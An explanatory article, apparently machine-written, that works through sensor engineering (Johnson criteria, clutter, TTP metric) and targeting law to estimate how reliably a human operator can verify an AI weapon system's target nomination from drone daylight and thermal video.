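# What operators can identify from drone and infrared video when they confirm a machine's target nomination

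## What a confirming operator decides and from what picture

Some weapon systems use software to search sensor data for possible targets and mark matching objects or people on a video feed. Each mark is a nomination. In many of these systems, a person, the confirming operator, must look at the feed and accept or reject the nomination before any attack. Governments cite this step when they defend the use of AI in targeting. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, a Pentagon official promises that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How much protection the human adds depends partly on care and training, but also on how much information about the person on the ground reaches the screen, which the operator can do little to change.

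In a hypothetical case, a drone is 4,000 m from a person standing beside a track. It carries a daylight camera with 1280 by 720 pixels and a thermal camera with 640 by 512, each with a horizontal field of view of 2.0°. A radio link carries the video at 3 megabits per second, and the picture arrives 2 seconds late. Software draws a box around the person and labels the person a possible fighter, and the operator must accept or reject the nomination.

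### From the scene to the screen

A pixel is the smallest patch of the scene that a digital camera records separately, as a single value. The field of view is the angle that the whole picture covers. At 4,000 m, a 2.0° field of view spans 2 × 4,000 × tan(1.0°), or about 140 m. Dividing that width by the number of pixels in a row gives the ground sample distance, the width of the scene that one pixel covers at the target, which is about 11 cm for the daylight camera and 22 cm for the thermal one. Engineers also count in cycles, or line pairs, each made up of a dark bar next to a light bar. Showing one cycle takes at least two pixels, so the finest stripes that the daylight camera could record at this distance are each about 11 cm wide.

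The daylight camera records reflected light, while the thermal camera records mainly the heat that objects give off, in the mid-wave infrared (about 3 to 5 micrometres) or the long-wave infrared (about 8 to 12), two bands in which air is fairly transparent. The thermal camera needs no light, and a warm body can stand out sharply against cool ground in its pictures, but they show little or nothing of printed colours and markings. A short-wave infrared camera (about 1 to 1.7 micrometres) is closer to a daylight camera because it also records mainly reflected light. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report on predicting what observers can make out through a sensor, warn that most people find pictures harder to interpret as the wavelength grows, and that untrained observers find thermal pictures very difficult.

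The picture passes through the atmosphere, lens, detector, encoder, link, decoder, display and eye before the operator judges it, and each can remove information.

The atmosphere mostly reduces contrast. Haze scatters sunlight into the camera's line of sight, which reduces the visible difference between a person and the ground behind. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) reviews Army models for thermal cameras that start with the temperature difference between the target and its surroundings, then reduce it to account for the air in between. The lens adds blur, partly through flaws and partly through diffraction, the unavoidable spreading of light at an opening.

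The detector adds a little more blur, because each pixel sums the light falling across its whole area. The detector also adds noise. In the theoretical limit, the signal grows with the number of electrons the light releases and the noise with the square root of that number, so a quarter of the light gives half the signal-to-noise ratio. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs illustrate blur and noise with thermal pictures of a tank. After a drive, the tank's engine and road wheels glow, but at long range they are too blurred for the observer to make out. Once the tank has cooled, the observer has to turn up the gain to see it, which also amplifies the noise.

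Then the encoder compresses the video to fit the link. If the daylight camera delivers 30 frames a second at 24 bits per pixel, it produces about 660 megabits per second. The link can carry 3 megabits of video per second, less than half of one percent of the raw data. Much of the raw data is repetition, so far less information is lost than that figure suggests. But encoders use few bits for fine, low-contrast texture, which may be all that shows of a dark object held against dark clothing. The link can also lose part of the compressed video, and the decoder may fill the gap with material from an earlier frame. Transmission and processing add latency, the delay before an event in the scene appears on the screen. During a 2-second delay, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 3 metres.

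Glare on the display or bad settings can reduce contrast further. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs point out that even with a perfect imager, the observer would still be limited by human vision, which is worse at distinguishing greys on a dim screen. They cite military pilots flying at night without goggles, who dim their instrument displays to between 0.1 and 0.3 foot-lamberts to keep their eyes adapted to the dark. The low end of daylight vision is around 10 foot-lamberts.

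These losses can be hard to notice. When Vollmerhausen and Jacobs blurred a standard test photograph and added noise, the high-contrast details stayed visible and the low-contrast ones disappeared. A feed can therefore look crisp along the edge of a roof even though it has lost the faint differences that would distinguish a rifle from a spade. Enlarging a frame does not restore them, because it only makes the same pixels bigger.

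### The legal duty to verify

The law of armed conflict starts from the principle of distinction, which requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and direct attacks only at military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states the rule. The International Court of Justice called it "intransgressible" in 1996, as Dinstein notes in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under the Current Jus in Bello*. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts this rule as customary law, according to the Military.com explainer *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025).

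Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objects are neither civilians nor civilian objects, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Many states read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military and humanitarian considerations. On that reading, an operator with one video feed and ten seconds to decide is not required to have information that nobody could have obtained. But the duty also applies to planners, who choose the camera, the distance and the data link, and it is hard to excuse a poor picture as the best feasible if they could easily have improved it.

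Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. American lawyers have argued over this presumption for years, and the Department of Defense used to reject it in its Law of War Manual. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the Manual's objection that the presumption would demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". Even then the Manual ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The department reversed itself in July 2023. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* carries the official announcement, which lists a revised section on assessing information before an attack and a new one on feasible precautions to verify targets. The 2023 version still appears to be in force, since the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection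 with United States Military Operations* (2026) refers readers to it.

Under the new text, the presumption is "the starting point" for a decision-maker's good-faith judgement on the available information. How much information would overcome it remains open, and Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a critical post on practical concerns, objects that the Manual does not specify an amount. The post on uncertainty in attack in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series argues that the guidance is usable as it stands because it tells forces to act in good faith, consider the available information and take feasible precautions. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, describes the general requirement as "a reasonable level of certainty". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single fixed threshold because,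 in their view, it does not reflect how militaries actually target.

So the law sets no threshold that an engineer could test a feed against, but an engineer can still work out how much a given feed could help settle a doubt. If the feed cannot distinguish a fighter from a farmer, watching it for longer does not weaken the presumption that the person is a civilian, and any evidence that overcomes the presumption has to come from another source.

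### Two meanings of "identification"

Much confusion about confirmation comes from engineers and lawyers using "identification" differently. In sensor engineering, detection means that an observer can tell that something of possible military interest is there, recognition means that the observer can tell its class, and identification means that the observer can tell which member of the class it is. Ratches and colleagues give trucks, personnel carriers and tanks as examples of classes, and the M60, M48 and Stalin as members of the tank class. An engineer who promises identification at 4,000 m may mean that a trained observer can tell a T-62 tank from a T-72. A lawyer who asks for identification wants to know whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, and there is no reason to expect that a camera good enough to distinguish the tanks will also show this.

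The official American term, positive identification (PID), does not clear this up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) defines it as "identification derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics", and lists visual recognition, electronic support systems, friend-or-foe systems and "other physics-based identification techniques". This definition is close to the engineer's sense and mentions neither civilian status nor a level of confidence. The same instruction leaves each combatant command to set its own PID procedures and requirements, so operators in different commands may work to different standards even with identical feeds. A neighbouring entry defines combat identification as a characterisation of detected objects accurate enough to support an engagement, which is closer to the decision itself.

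This wording may no longer be current. A later edition has replaced the 2015 instruction, and the Joint Chiefs took the PID definition from their targeting doctrine, JP 3-60. They revised that doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but according to NDTV the 2018 edition is the newest the public can read. The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction on civilian harm, *DoDI 3000.17*, defines "civilian casualty" and "civilian harm" in its glossary but not positive identification. When a report says an operator "had PID", it therefore helps to ask exactly what the operator had established and from what information.

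### What a picture can show about status

Some facts that bear on a person's status do have a visible side. In the example, each runs into trouble of its own.

| Visible sign | What it may indicate | Why the feed may leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | A fighter | A rifle is nearly a metre long but only a few centimetres thick, less than one 11 cm pixel. Tools can have the same outline, and civilians own rifles in many places. |
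| Uniform | Membership of armed forces | Pattern and insignia need fine detail and often colour, and a thermal camera shows little of either. |
| Red cross or red crescent | Medical staff, whom the law protects | An armband is about as wide as one daylight pixel. |
| Age | A child, very probably a civilian | Judging height needs a known scale, and a steep view foreshortens the body. |
| Surrender or injury | A person out of the fight, whom nobody may attack | A gesture may last a second or two. A wounded person lying still can look like one taking cover. |

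An object thinner than a pixel can still darken or lighten that pixel, so a rifle may leave a trace. But the operator cannot see the shape that would identify it as a rifle.

Other facts cannot be seen at all. An analysis from the Reiss Center on Law and Security explains that members of non-state armed groups often live among civilians and wear no uniform, so states look to other factors, such as the functions a person performs for the group. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) also defines a target by its function, as an entity or object "that performs a function for the adversary", but the same passage makes the target's characteristics the basis for detecting and identifying it. A camera records those characteristics. It may catch a person planting a bomb, and hours of watching can reveal conduct that a ten-second look would miss. But it cannot record whose orders that person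 follows, or whether a man carrying sacks to a compound is its cook or its quartermaster.

For this reason, operators rarely decide from the feed alone. Voss writes that certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always rests on intelligence analysis, and a weak feed does not by itself make an attack unlawful. It does affect how much the confirmation verifies. If the operator accepts a nomination because of a file listing who lives in the compound, and the software used the same file, the operator has verified very little from the video.

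### Feed limits and operator errors

The feed limit is the highest rate of correct identification that trained, attentive observers reach from a given feed. It depends on both the feed and what observers are asked to identify. The daylight picture in the example might let them reliably tell a person from a vehicle but not a rifle from a spade.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such observers watch many people through this feed, half of them armed, and judge correctly 70 times in 100. Guessing would be right 50 times. An operator who scores 58 is losing 12 points to something personal, such as fatigue, haste or carelessness. Overtrust, accepting a nomination because the machine made it, is a recognised worry and can lower the score in the same way. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language account of the report on the 2026 doctrine, relays a caution in it against relying too heavily on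 AI outputs without human control. Training, rest and supervision can recover those 12 points. The other 30 errors remain however hard the operator looks, and only a better picture or another source of information can reduce them.

The distinction between a poor picture and an inattentive operator matters most after something has gone wrong. If an inquiry blames an operator for missing what no trained observer could have seen, it will recommend more training, and the next operator will miss it too. An inquiry can just as easily blame a blurred picture when the operator barely looked. The two causes also interact, because operators are more tempted to accept the machine's nomination when the picture shows them less.

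The Army's models help to separate the effects of the picture from those of the operator's state of mind because they leave the latter out. Ratches and colleagues note in a footnote that training, motivation and reward also influence performance, and that the models have never included them. The models are therefore a poor guide to how one tired operator will perform, but a reasonable first estimate of what the picture allows. That estimate needs caution because, according to another footnote, observers in the underlying field tests were told to respond only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely low. A confirming operator who must answer every nomination, often quickly, cannot hold back when unsure.

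Working out a feed limit then takes these steps:

1. Put the operator's question in visible terms ("is this person holding a rifle?") and set aside the parts of the legal question that no camera can answer.
2. Count the pixels and cycles across the target at its actual distance.
3. Correct that count for contrast, blur and noise.
4. Compare the result with thresholds that researchers measured on people, in the same band.
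5. Estimate what compression and lost data remove at the link's bit rate.
6. Check whether delay, frame rate and viewing time still let the operator see the decisive moment.
7. Show trained observers recorded feeds with known answers, and calculate how many wrong nominations they could catch.
8. If that number is too low, change the distance, lens, band or link, and repeat.
9. Compare the method's answers with investigated strikes, where inquiries have established who was actually on the ground.

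## Counting pixels on the target with the Johnson criteria

The standard way to predict from a pixel count what an observer can make out comes from John Johnson of the US Army's research laboratories at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. In the 1950s the Army was developing image intensifiers, which amplify faint light so that soldiers can see at night, and needed a way to compare them. Testing every device on every vehicle at every distance would have taken far too long, so Johnson proposed using striped test charts. In a paper of October 1958, he worked out how fine a pattern of stripes an observer must be able to see through a device to recognise a target such as a tank. With that figure, anyone can measure a new device with a chart and calculate how far away it will show a tank well enough to be recognised.

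Engineers call his figures the Johnson criteria. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that nobody at first expected the criteria to be used outside Johnson's own branch of the Army. They became the basis of target acquisition models for the next fifty years.

### Johnson's experiment

Johnson worked in a laboratory with trained observers and models of military equipment. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991), a study for the US Air Force, describes his procedure. Johnson moved a target to the distance at which observers could only just detect it through the image intensifier. He then placed a bar pattern with the same contrast in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could only just tell them apart. He counted how many cycles of that pattern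 fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He did the same for orientation (which way the target faces), recognition and identification.

Suppose observers can only just recognise a truck 2 m high, and at the same distance can only just separate stripes that repeat every 50 cm. Four of these cycles fit into the truck's height, so recognising the truck takes four cycles. The figure does not include the distance, so it also applies to other distances and devices.

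Johnson tested nine targets, seen from the side: four kinds of light or transport vehicle, three tanks, a howitzer and a standing soldier. The number of cycles needed for each task was similar across the targets. The table gives his averages, his figures for the soldier, and the values the Army later adopted in ACQUIRE, a program that predicts how far away observers can perform each task.

| Task | Johnson's average (cycles) | Johnson's standing soldier | ACQUIRE |
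|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 1.8 | not used |
| Classification | not used | not used | 1.5 |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

In ACQUIRE, classification means telling broad classes of vehicle apart, such as tracked from wheeled. Individual targets differed a fair amount from the averages. Identifying the half-track took 5.0 cycles, while the truck and the soldier took 8.0 each. Detecting the soldier also took more cycles than detecting any of the vehicles.

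Donohue criticizes how little Johnson published. The 1958 paper includes no raw data, doesn't describe the observers' experience, and doesn't define the backgrounds or even the terms "recognition" and "identification". Johnson later became more cautious. In 1974 he and his colleague Walter Lawson extended the method to thermal cameras, lowered the recognition figure to 3.0, and called the numbers "representative values", warning against treating them as rigid.

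### How ACQUIRE changed the measure of size

Johnson's count depends on which dimension of the target is measured. Ratches explains in *Night Vision modeling*, a 1999 history of the Army's models, that the early thermal models used the height of a vehicle and the width of a man. Using one dimension was an acceptable simplification for the first thermal cameras, which scanned the scene in lines and resolved detail differently along the lines and across them. Later cameras had two-dimensional detector arrays, and experiments with simulated pictures showed that predictions improved when the model included resolution in both directions.

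ACQUIRE, introduced around 1990, therefore uses the square root of the target's visible area. In the shared example, the person's outline covers about 0.56 square metres, which gives the "characteristic size" of 0.75 m. The Army then adjusted the thresholds so that the new model still agreed with its old field trials. Johnson's thresholds are therefore meant for use with the smallest dimension and ACQUIRE's with the square root of the area, although people often mix them.

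The visible area also depends on the band. In Ratches's example, a truck's canvas cover may be as warm as the surrounding air and so disappear from a thermal picture, although a daylight camera would show it plainly. A thick coat could hide part of a person's outline in the same way.

### From cycles to a probability

Johnson's thresholds mark the point at which half of the attempts succeed. For other counts, the Army's models use a curve:

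P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

Here P is the probability of success, N is the number of cycles across the target in the feed, and N50 is the threshold for the task. The formula gives 50% when N equals N50 and about 11% when N is half of N50. Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, calculates that reaching 90% takes 1.75 times the threshold.

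In the shared example, each pixel of the daylight camera covers 10.9 cm, so the person's 0.75 m spans 6.9 pixels, or 3.4 cycles at two pixels per cycle. With Johnson's recognition threshold of 4.0, N/N50 is 0.86 and E is 3.30. Raising 0.86 to the power 3.30 gives 0.61, and dividing 0.61 by 1.61 gives a 38% probability of recognition. The same steps with a threshold of 6.4 give a 13% probability of identification. The thermal camera's pixels are twice as wide, so the person spans only 1.7 cycles, and the probabilities fall to 7% for recognition and 2% for identification.

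This calculation pairs Johnson's averages with ACQUIRE's measure of size. Two more consistent pairings show how much that matters, taking a person's width as 0.5 m:

| Thresholds and size | Daylight: recognition | Daylight: identification | Thermal: recognition | Thermal: identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's averages, 0.75 m | 38% | 13% | 7% | 2% |
| ACQUIRE's values, 0.75 m | 62% | 15% | 15% | 3% |
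| Johnson's soldier, 0.5 m | 17% | 3% | 3% | under 1% |

Identification would usually fail under all three pairings. Their results for recognition with the daylight camera differ widely, so the 38% figure is only a rough estimate. Even where the model suits the target, Ratches says its range predictions are accurate to within about 20%. An error of that size could put the 38% figure anywhere from 26% to 56%.

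The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Leachtenauer notes that other researchers have used a fixed exponent of 1.73, which means a 90% probability of success requires 3.56 times the threshold instead of 1.75 times. That exponent raises the daylight identification figure from 13% to 25%. The method is most dependable near the threshold and much less dependable well above or below it, where operators would perform very well or very poorly.

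Donohue reproduces later definitions by Lucien Biberman, who gives a house, a truck and a man as examples of recognition, and a motel, a pickup truck and a policeman as examples of identification. On those definitions, the 38% is the chance of recognising that the object in the box is a person at all. Identification is closer to the operator's question, but it still does not mean telling whether someone is armed.

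### Looking down at a person

Johnson's observers saw their targets from the side, but a drone looks down, and the steeper its view, the smaller a standing person appears. This effect can be estimated by treating the person as an upright column whose outline covers 0.56 square metres from the side and 0.12 from directly above, where only the head and shoulders show. At an angle θ below the horizontal, the visible area is 0.56 × cos θ + 0.12 × sin θ. The table uses a fixed distance of 4,000 m, the daylight camera and Johnson's averages.

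| Angle below the horizontal | Characteristic size | Cycles | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.75 m | 3.4 | 38% | 13% |
| 45° | 0.69 m | 3.2 | 32% | 11% |
| 60° | 0.62 m | 2.8 | 25% | 8% |
| 90° | 0.35 m | 1.6 | 6% | 2% |

A 45° view loses few cycles, but a view from nearly overhead loses more than half. The observer may also need more cycles from above than from the side, which the table does not account for. Leachtenauer compares several older experiments on vehicles. When observers saw models at an oblique angle, their performance levelled off at about 10 scan lines across the vehicle. From directly above, observers needed about 30 lines for tanks and at least 45 for trucks and engineering equipment. He suggests that observers can identify most vehicles from the side by their outline alone, but from above they have to make out smaller details inside the outline.

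An unfavourable angle can also make recognition harder at ground level. In the 1974 work, recognising a model battleship took about 3 cycles from the side but 5.5 from near the bow, though this result came from a single observer. When the target is a person, the steep view shows the full length of a rifle held level, but the body no longer appears in the familiar upright shape that would help the operator see how the person is holding the rifle.

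### Common misreadings of the numbers

A Johnson threshold marks the point at which half of attempts succeed, though many people read it as the point at which a camera becomes reliable. A manufacturer that promises identification at 4,000 m on this basis is therefore promising a 50% success rate. Raising that rate to 90% requires 11.2 cycles instead of 6.4, or about 22 pixels across 0.75 m. The daylight camera in the example supplies 7 pixels. To reach 22 with the same 2.0° view, the drone would have to come within about 1,200 m of the person. The 90% figure is also a group average. Sjaardema and colleagues cite work by the Army analyst John Mazz, who found that individual observers differed from one another by much more than chance would explain.

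The formula's percentage is also easy to confuse with a score on a yes-or-no question. The formula's probability falls to zero as the number of cycles approaches zero, but operators guessing whether each person was armed would still be right half the time if half the people were. If operators can make out the answer in 13% of cases and guess in the rest, they will be right in 13% plus half of the remaining 87%, or about 56% of cases. Both figures describe the same poor picture. The Army's newer TTP metric explicitly corrects for guessing.

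Converting pixels to cycles at two pixels per cycle works only when the bars line up exactly with the pixels. If the pattern shifts sideways by half a pixel, every pixel receives half of a dark bar and half of a light one, and the stripes blur into an even grey. Leachtenauer calls the two-to-one conversion "only a crude approximation", and a researcher cited by Sjaardema and colleagues estimated that his television system needed three scan lines per cycle. At three pixels per cycle, the daylight camera puts 2.3 cycles across the person instead of 3.4, which lowers the probability of recognition from 38% to 15% and of identification from 13% to 5%.

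The most serious mistake a confirming operator can make with these criteria is to apply values for vehicles to people. Eight of Johnson's nine targets were vehicles or guns, and the later ACQUIRE values also describe vehicles. Overall size is a useful guide for such targets only because larger ones tend to have larger distinguishing parts. Leachtenauer doubts that this holds even for military equipment. In one study of aircraft seen from above, observers needed from 3 to 44 lines to identify them, and confused aircraft that looked alike, such as those with similar engine intakes. Observers also confused similar letters of the alphabet, mixing up F and P 60 times but never F and L. He concludes that observers identify an object when they can see the feature that distinguishes it from the alternatives, whatever the object's overall size.

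In a study of aerial photographs that he reviews, observers needed one to two cycles across a small feature to answer questions about it, such as how many engines an aircraft had or where roof vents were. By this rough guide, an operator who has to make out the thickness of a rifle, say 5 cm, needs pixels 2.5 cm wide to get a single cycle across it, less than a quarter of the width of the daylight camera's pixels. This calculation does not use the person's 0.75 m, so tests with people and hand-held objects are a better basis for judging the feed than Johnson's averages.

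### Clutter

Johnson's thresholds also leave out the background. Rocks, bushes, shadows and patches of warm ground can resemble a target or break up its outline, and engineers call this clutter. David Schmieder and Marshall Weathersby measured its effect in the early 1980s. They divided each scene into square cells about twice as tall as the target, calculated how much the brightness varied within each cell, and averaged the results. They then compared the target's signal with that average. Donohue reports the cycles that their observers needed to detect a target:

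| Success rate | Low clutter | Moderate clutter | High clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 (estimated) |

Clutter was low if the target's signal was more than ten times as strong as the clutter, and high if the signal was weaker than the clutter. Johnson's detection threshold of 1.0 matches the moderate case between these two.

The thermal camera in the example puts 1.7 cycles across the person. With moderate clutter, that is enough for 90% detection. With high clutter, Schmieder and Weathersby measured 30% detection at 2.0 cycles and 10% at 1.4, so an operator would detect the person about one time in five. With the daylight camera's 3.4 cycles, the operator would detect the person between 50% and 80% of the time.

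Other experiments also show that clutter matters, but the size of the effect varies. Mazz sorted infrared scenes into four groups by eye and found that the detection threshold rose from 1.3 to 2.5 cycles as the scenes became more complicated. False detections also became more common, which is a concern for anyone who has to reject wrong nominations. The thresholds he collected from earlier tests ranged from 0.75 to 4.1 cycles across 24 infrared tests, with an average of 1.8, and from 0.72 to 11.7 cycles across eight visible-light tests. The standard ACQUIRE detection value of 0.75 equals the lowest of those infrared thresholds. The tests differed in their targets, distances, time limits and observers, so clutter explains only part of the spread.

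A plain background does not always make vehicles easier to detect. In a 1970 experiment, about 20% more observers detected vehicles against foliage than against sand, probably because the vehicles contrasted less with the sand.

The Army tried to combine the two effects in a 2005 model called Detect05, which sets the detection threshold with a formula:

N50 = 0.75 × C × ((C/ΔT)² + 1)

C is 1 for low clutter and rises to 2.7 for high clutter. ΔT, in degrees, combines the target's average temperature difference from the background with the temperature variation across the target. With a ΔT of 3 degrees, the threshold is 0.83 cycles in low clutter and 3.7 in high clutter. With those thresholds, Johnson's formula gives the thermal camera about a 95% chance of detecting the person in low clutter and about 9% in high clutter. Someone still has to choose C. Schmieder and Weathersby published their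 clutter measure in 1983, but Ratches wrote in 1999 that an expert had to pick the threshold for a search because "we do not know how to quantify clutter".

The nomination box shows the operator where to look, which removes much of the search. The operator must still distinguish a person from a bush of similar size and brightness inside the box, and the software may have put the box there by mistake because of the bush. These experiments tested only detection, so they cannot show how much clutter raises the thresholds for recognition and identification, but it would be optimistic to assume it has no effect.

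### Coverage against detail

The simplest way to put more pixels on the person is to narrow the view. If the daylight camera zooms from 2.0° to 0.5°, each pixel covers 2.7 cm, and the person spans 27.5 pixels, or 13.75 cycles. Johnson's formula then gives a 96% probability of identification, or 79% with the fixed exponent of 1.73, provided the lens and the air are good enough for those pixels to record real detail. Both figures are far higher than 13%, but they apply only to the tasks in Johnson's table.

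The frame now covers only 35 m by 20 m, about a sixteenth of the area of the earlier 140 m by 79 m frame. A person walking sideways from its centre at 1.4 metres per second leaves it after about 12 seconds. The operator also loses sight of the surroundings, including anyone about to walk into the area of an attack. With one camera, the operator can zoom in to examine the person and out to check the surroundings, but cannot do both at once. Analysts describe this kind of view as looking through a "soda straw", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed drone spy system fails testing, according to draft report* (2011).

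Designers can try to avoid this trade-off by adding pixels, but the number needed grows quickly. *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, by the developers of the ARGUS-IS airborne camera, states that covering one square kilometre at 15 cm per pixel takes more than 44 million pixels. Their design combined 368 five-megapixel detectors, or about 1.8 billion pixels in all, to distinguish and track people and vehicles over tens of square kilometres. At 15 cm per pixel, the person in the example spans 2.5 cycles, for which Johnson's formula gives a 98% probability of detection but only 19% for recognition and 6% for identification. Such a camera could follow a person across a town as a moving dot but would show little about who the person is.

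The data link also limits how much video users can see. The developers planned to send down at least 65 windows of 640 by 480 pixels, which users could steer around the scene. Sixty-five windows hold about 20 million pixels, roughly 1% of what the camera records at any moment.

The US Air Force ran into the problem with Gorgon Stare, a set of five daylight and four infrared cameras carried in pods on a Reaper drone and meant to watch a whole village or small city at once. Testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida began trials in October 2010, and a draft of their report leaked the following January. Winslow Wheeler, a defence-budget analyst and frequent Pentagon critic, quoted it at length in CounterPunch's *The Problems with the Gorgon Stare Surveillance System* (2011). The daylight pictures sent down during flight were good enough to find and track vehicles but not "dismounts", the military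 term for people on foot. The infrared pictures were "marginally sufficient to track vehicles" and "not sufficient to track dismounts". The testers judged the system "not operationally effective" and recommended against deploying it.

The Air Force disputed how much this proved. According to FlightGlobal, David Deptula, a retired general who had been the Air Force's head of intelligence and surveillance, objected that most of the data came from the early flights, when the team was still having procedural problems. The testers paused in November for changes to the software and the pod, then resumed and reached a total of 20 flights and 234 hours. They kept their overall verdict. The Air Force replied that fixes for some of the faults were already in place.

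Besides coarse pixels, the draft described black gaps where the pictures from neighbouring cameras met, differences in contrast between the infrared cameras, and missing frames. Wheeler added that a workaround for the limited bandwidth had reduced the picture quality further. The trials therefore cannot show how much of the failure to track people came from spreading the pixels over a large area. But they do show that a system could follow vehicles by day and still lose the people who got out of them, as one would expect from a count of cycles.

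The Air Force deployed Gorgon Stare anyway. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lieutenant General Larry James, then the service's intelligence chief, later called the first version "very successful in Afghanistan". Covering the same 4 km by 4 km area as that version at the 10.9 cm per pixel of the shared example would take about 1,460 copies of the daylight camera, and Johnson's formula would still give only a 13% chance of identification. A wide-area camera can help soldiers see where vehicles go and where people gather, but if software nominates a person from its pictures, the confirming operator will need a second camera with a much narrower view.

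## Adding contrast, blur and noise to the pixel count

Suppose two drones film the same person from 4,000 m, each with the example's daylight camera, one through clear air and the other through haze with its lens slightly out of focus. Both feeds put 6.9 pixels across the person. In the clear feed, the operator may see where a dark jacket ends and lighter trousers begin, but in the hazy one the person appears as an upright smudge.

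Johnson's method partly accounts for this difference because it counts the stripes that observers can see at the target's contrast, not those the camera can record. But it keeps only one number, the width of the finest visible stripes. Two feeds with the same limit get the same score, even if all coarser detail is bold in one and faint in the other. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason.

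The method worked for decades because, in older cameras, finer visible detail usually came with stronger contrast at every size. Digital cameras weakened that link. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs explain in their Army report that the finest detail in a digital picture depends mostly on pixel spacing, and that software can sharpen the picture without changing that limit. Noise also causes problems for the method because, as the researcher Fred Rosell pointed out for years, observers need more cycles across a target when noise limits the picture than when blur does.

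### From the eye's threshold to the TTP metric

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's replacement, the Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, starts from measurements of human vision. Experimenters show an observer two fields, one blank and one with faint stripes, and ask which has the stripes. They find the contrast at which the observer is right 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and always being right. Contrast here is the difference in brightness between the light and dark stripes divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, so it runs from 0 for an even grey to 1 for black and white. Repeating the test with stripes of different widths gives the contrast threshold function, a curve showing the faintest visible contrast at each width. On a bright display, people can see medium-width stripes at the lowest contrast.

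The camera raises these thresholds. If blur removes half the contrast of stripes of a certain width, those stripes need twice as much contrast in the scene before the observer can see them. Noise raises the threshold further:

threshold through the camera = (eye's threshold ÷ fraction of contrast left after blur) × √(1 + α²σ²/L²)

Here σ is the noise on the display, L is the display's average brightness, and α is a constant. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs set α from an experiment in which three observers read bar charts through image intensifiers, and they use the same value for every type of camera. Noise adds to σ mainly when its grain is about as wide as the stripes, because fine grain hides narrow stripes much better than broad blotches do.

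Their report works through a camera with 640 by 480 pixels. It measures stripes in cycles per milliradian, a milliradian being the angle that one metre covers at a distance of one kilometre. These are some of its values:

| Cycles per milliradian | Contrast left after blur | Eye's threshold | Threshold through the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.0059 | 0.0062 |
| 2.5 | 65% | 0.0027 | 0.0044 |
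| 5.0 | 17% | 0.0046 | 0.027 |
| 7.5 | 2% | 0.0082 | 0.42 |

The pixels in this camera are close enough together to record 7.5 cycles per milliradian. But an observer would see stripes that fine only if their contrast were at least 0.42, and few things in an ordinary scene have that much contrast.

The metric then compares the target's contrast with the threshold at every stripe width and adds up the results:

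TTP = ∫ √(C / T(f)) df

C is the target's contrast after the atmosphere has reduced it, T(f) is the contrast threshold through the camera at f cycles per milliradian, and the integral covers every f at which C exceeds T(f). Johnson's metric is the same integral with 1 in place of the square root, so all visible stripes count equally. Under the TTP metric, stripes at nine times the threshold count three times as much as barely visible ones, and each further increase in contrast adds less because of the square root.

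C includes brightness differences within the target as well as the difference between the target's average brightness and the background's. A person in a white shirt and black trousers may have the same average brightness as a grey road and still have plenty of contrast.

For the 640 by 480 camera, the finest visible stripes on a target with a contrast of 0.10 are at about 6.3 cycles per milliradian. If haze cuts the contrast to 0.025, the limit falls to about 4.9. Johnson's measure drops by 22%, while the TTP value drops by about 55% because it also reflects the lower contrast of the stripes that remain visible.

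The last steps resemble Johnson's. Multiplying the TTP value by the target's size and dividing by its distance gives V, the number of cycles across the target under the new metric. The probability of success is then:

P = (V/V50)^E / (1 + (V/V50)^E), where E = 1.51 + 0.24 × (V/V50)

V50 is the value of V at which observers succeed half the time, not counting lucky guesses.

### The daylight camera at 4,000 m

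The example's daylight camera has 1280 pixels across 2.0°, or 36.7 per milliradian. At two pixels per cycle, it can record stripes as fine as 18.3 cycles per milliradian. A full calculation would also account for the lens, noise, display and weather. For simplicity, we assume that the square-root term averages 3 over the range up to 18.3. That is reasonable for a faint target in clear air, since a target with a contrast of 0.10 would average about 2.9 through the 640 by 480 camera.

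1. The TTP value is 18.3 × 3, or 55 cycles per milliradian.
2. The person's 0.75 m at 4 km covers 0.1875 milliradians, so V is 55 × 0.1875, or 10.3.
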